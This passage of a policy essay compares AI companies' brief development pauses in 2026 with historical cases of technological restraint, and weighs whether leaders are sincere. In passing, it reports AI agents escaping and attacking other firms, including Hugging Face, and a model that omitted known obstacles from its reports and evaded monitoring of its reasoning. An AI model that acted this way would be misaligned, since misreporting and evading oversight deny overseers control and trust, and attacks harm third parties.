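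GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the model OpenAI shelved, was safer in some respects at most. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. It was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public that met its "high" threshold for the ability to improve AI. The test comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so the new model may still have been safer than the shelved one. But OpenAI knew about these problems when it released the model.

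OpenAI therefore stops when it learns of a specific fault, but continues once it has repaired it. In response to the agents' escapes, it isolated its systems better and asked for more evidence of alignment during training, but it did not give up on more capable models. Ethyl had likewise made its factories safer and kept selling the additive.

### Anthropic's slower pace

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. A new version that took effect in February 2026 dropped the pledge, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company that follows such a policy may know about a danger and continue because of its rivals.

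Anthropic became more cautious after the summer's incidents. In August it said it had halted external hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. In a September essay, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a misaligned group of agents would do. He feared that such a group might be able to take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. Employees also signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which his essay links to.

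He had rejected a pause in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them. He now thinks that an extra year or two of work on today's models could greatly reduce the risk. He changed both his belief and his proposals in response to new evidence, much as the honest-mistake view predicts.

The steps Anthropic took on its own were more modest. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The article says that no incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems during it. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), dozens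 of engineers moved from improving the models' abilities to working on security and safety, while smaller research projects continued.

Six weeks is 6% to 12% of the year or two that Amodei thinks would help. Under his other measure, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable, but he wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days.

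Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes for the sake of argument that AI will become extremely capable after six more generations of models. The waits would then add up to 84 days, whereas 90-day waits would add up to almost a year and a half. The actual delay would be shorter in both cases if researchers can do other useful work while they wait.

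A company in a race would accept a long delay if the law imposed the same delay on everyone, but only a short one if no other company had to delay. The students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok, but wanted to be paid to leave by themselves, had similar preferences.

### Why an agreement is hard to reach

Altman said he agreed with Amodei about the pace of development and promised to let outside evaluators into OpenAI. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Musk did not support any specific policy and that his company xAI had raised $20 billion to develop its AI faster.

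The US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, rejected a slowdown. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused, and that China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. China had some grounds for suspicion, because the plan would combine cooperation on safety with continued limits on the chips China can buy. The White House accord of late September is only voluntary.

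An agreement between companies would also need a shared measure of how capable a model is. OpenAI proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI's chief scientist admits perplexity is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify who would check the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. Amodei wants public agencies or licensed outsiders to test models and have the power to block them.

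OpenAI complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether others follow comparable standards, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. That is a real obstacle, but the companies can remove part of it by letting evaluators confirm what they do.

### Knowing acceptance, sincere belief or publicity

People disagree about what explains this conduct. One reading is that the leaders mean what they say about the danger but accept it for money or glory, or because they fear being overtaken. Quartz reports that Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake a "trap" in a January 2026 essay. The dropped pledge and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra despite its known faults both fit this reading.

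A second reading is that they sincerely believe their own participation reduces the total risk. There is fairly good evidence that Amodei is sincere, since he was working on AI risks in 2016, years before Anthropic had anything to sell. But the belief may still be wrong. The selection effect that makes builders optimists applies to founders too, so they probably overestimate how much good their companies do. If the belief is wrong, they are mistaken about their company's influence rather than about AI.

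Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that AI could not be built safely. That promise only works if the company notices the danger in time, and Mowshowitz objects that Amodei does not explain why he thinks it would.

The third reading is that the warnings are publicity, since a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also telling investors that it is powerful. The timing is one reason for suspicion, as Evan Hubinger's warning went viral weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and Amodei's second essay came out 11 days after trading began. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that the training run was ever due to start in November, and adds that new models kept appearing during the autumn.

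Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic had disclosed the delay in October in its prospectus for investors, among the risks that could cost it revenue. Companies can face legal penalties for false statements in such documents, so the blog accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something and wasn't only seeking publicity. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% on the morning of the November essay, but an index was adding the company that day and funds that follow the index had to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

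A desire for publicity also explains OpenAI's conduct poorly. A company that only wanted attention would have little reason to shelve a finished model or stop its own staff from using its best systems. It would also have little reason to admit that its agents had attacked other companies, especially when the admission could lead to strict regulation. But someone can believe a warning and still time it to suit a share sale, so signs that a company sought publicity don't show that it was insincere.

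Knowing acceptance and sincere belief are harder to tell apart, and they probably apply to different people. Jacob Coxon describes the staff at OpenAI and Anthropic in contrasting ways, so a single explanation is unlikely to fit both companies.

### What explains who stopped

The cases differ in several ways at once:

| Case | What the builders believed | Cost of stopping | Competitors | Harm people could see | What happened |
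|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | Danger possible, size unknown | Months of delay | Many laboratories, often with the same funder | None | All paused, then resumed under rules |
| Mirror bacteria | Danger possibly extreme | Small, with no product for at least ten years | Few groups | None | Leading researchers gave up the goal |
| Leaded petrol | No danger to the public, or so the company said | Profits from a patented product | None with the same additive | Deaths of workers | Sales stopped for about a year, then continued for decades |
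| Advanced AI | Serious risk, according to several leaders | A share of a very large market | A few companies, mainly in two countries | Hacking, but no mass deaths | Companies paused for weeks, then continued |

The clearest difference between these cases is how much money the builders stood to lose by stopping. The biologists had little to lose and stopped before anyone was hurt, while Ethyl and the AI companies, which had a great deal to lose, resumed soon after a visible accident.

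The number of competitors explains less. Many laboratories could splice genes, and all of them paused, while Ethyl had no direct competitor and kept selling. Competition still matters for AI, because it makes a long pause more expensive for any company that pauses alone. But the history of leaded petrol suggests that removing competitors might not be enough to make an AI company stop, because a monopoly would still want its profits.

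Visible harm seems to affect when companies act and what they repair more than whether they continue. OpenAI's pauses followed incidents it could not ignore, and during both it mainly addressed the weaknesses those incidents had exposed. The biologists acted without any visible harm, so harm isn't necessary for restraint when restraint requires little sacrifice.

Four cases are too few to separate these causes reliably. The biologists who stopped were also academics, and they stopped early, before anyone had built factories or a career around the technology. Perhaps timing matters as much as profit, as Collingridge's dilemma would suggest. The table also includes only famous cases, so it omits researchers who quietly gave up or continued a dangerous project.

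In these cases, builders with little to lose stopped once a mistaken belief was corrected, but those with a lot to lose responded to warnings with repairs and short delays. The lead industry also had decades to influence what people believed about the danger of lead.

### Conduct that would separate the readings

Short pauses can't settle the argument about AI companies, because we would expect them under all three readings. Suppose a company sincerely trying to reduce the risk has a 60% chance of announcing a six-week delay, and a company that only wants publicity has a 40% chance. The announcement then multiplies the odds of sincerity by only 1.5. A year-long halt that let a rival take the lead might have a 20% chance for the sincere company and a 1% chance for the other, so it would multiply the odds by 20.

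The most informative test of leaders' motives would be an agreement that covered every serious competitor, including Chinese ones, and that outsiders could check. Leaders who want the profits, rather than only fearing their rivals, would probably look for exemptions or try to weaken the rules. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say now whether he would favour an indefinite pause if everyone took part. Amodei has called a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and an agreement would remove only the first objection. If he would refuse even then, his argument must rest largely on the benefits of AI or his confidence in its safety, and less on the threat from rivals.

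Such an agreement may never exist. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get all the leading developers to agree on a pace. But companies can also reveal their reasons without an agreement. If Anthropic believes its example makes other companies safer, it should check whether they follow that example, and change course if they copy its speed more than its precautions. It should also share safety methods that would help a rival catch up. A company that merely accepts the risk has no reason to do any of this.

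A public stopping rule would also help, if the company named in advance the test result that would make it stop and let an outsider run the test. The result would have to be one that could plausibly occur, because a promise to stop after an impossible event would never require the company to stop. Embedded evaluators could then report whether the company kept its promise when a release was due and a failed test was still secret. A company that cared only about publicity would be most likely to break its promise then.

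A smaller test will come in January 2027. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety work by then. Starting on time would prove little by itself, since the work might be finished. If Anthropic started even though the evaluators thought the work was unfinished, that would be evidence that it knowingly accepted the danger. If it delayed further while OpenAI continued to release new models, that would be better evidence of restraint than anything either company has done so far.
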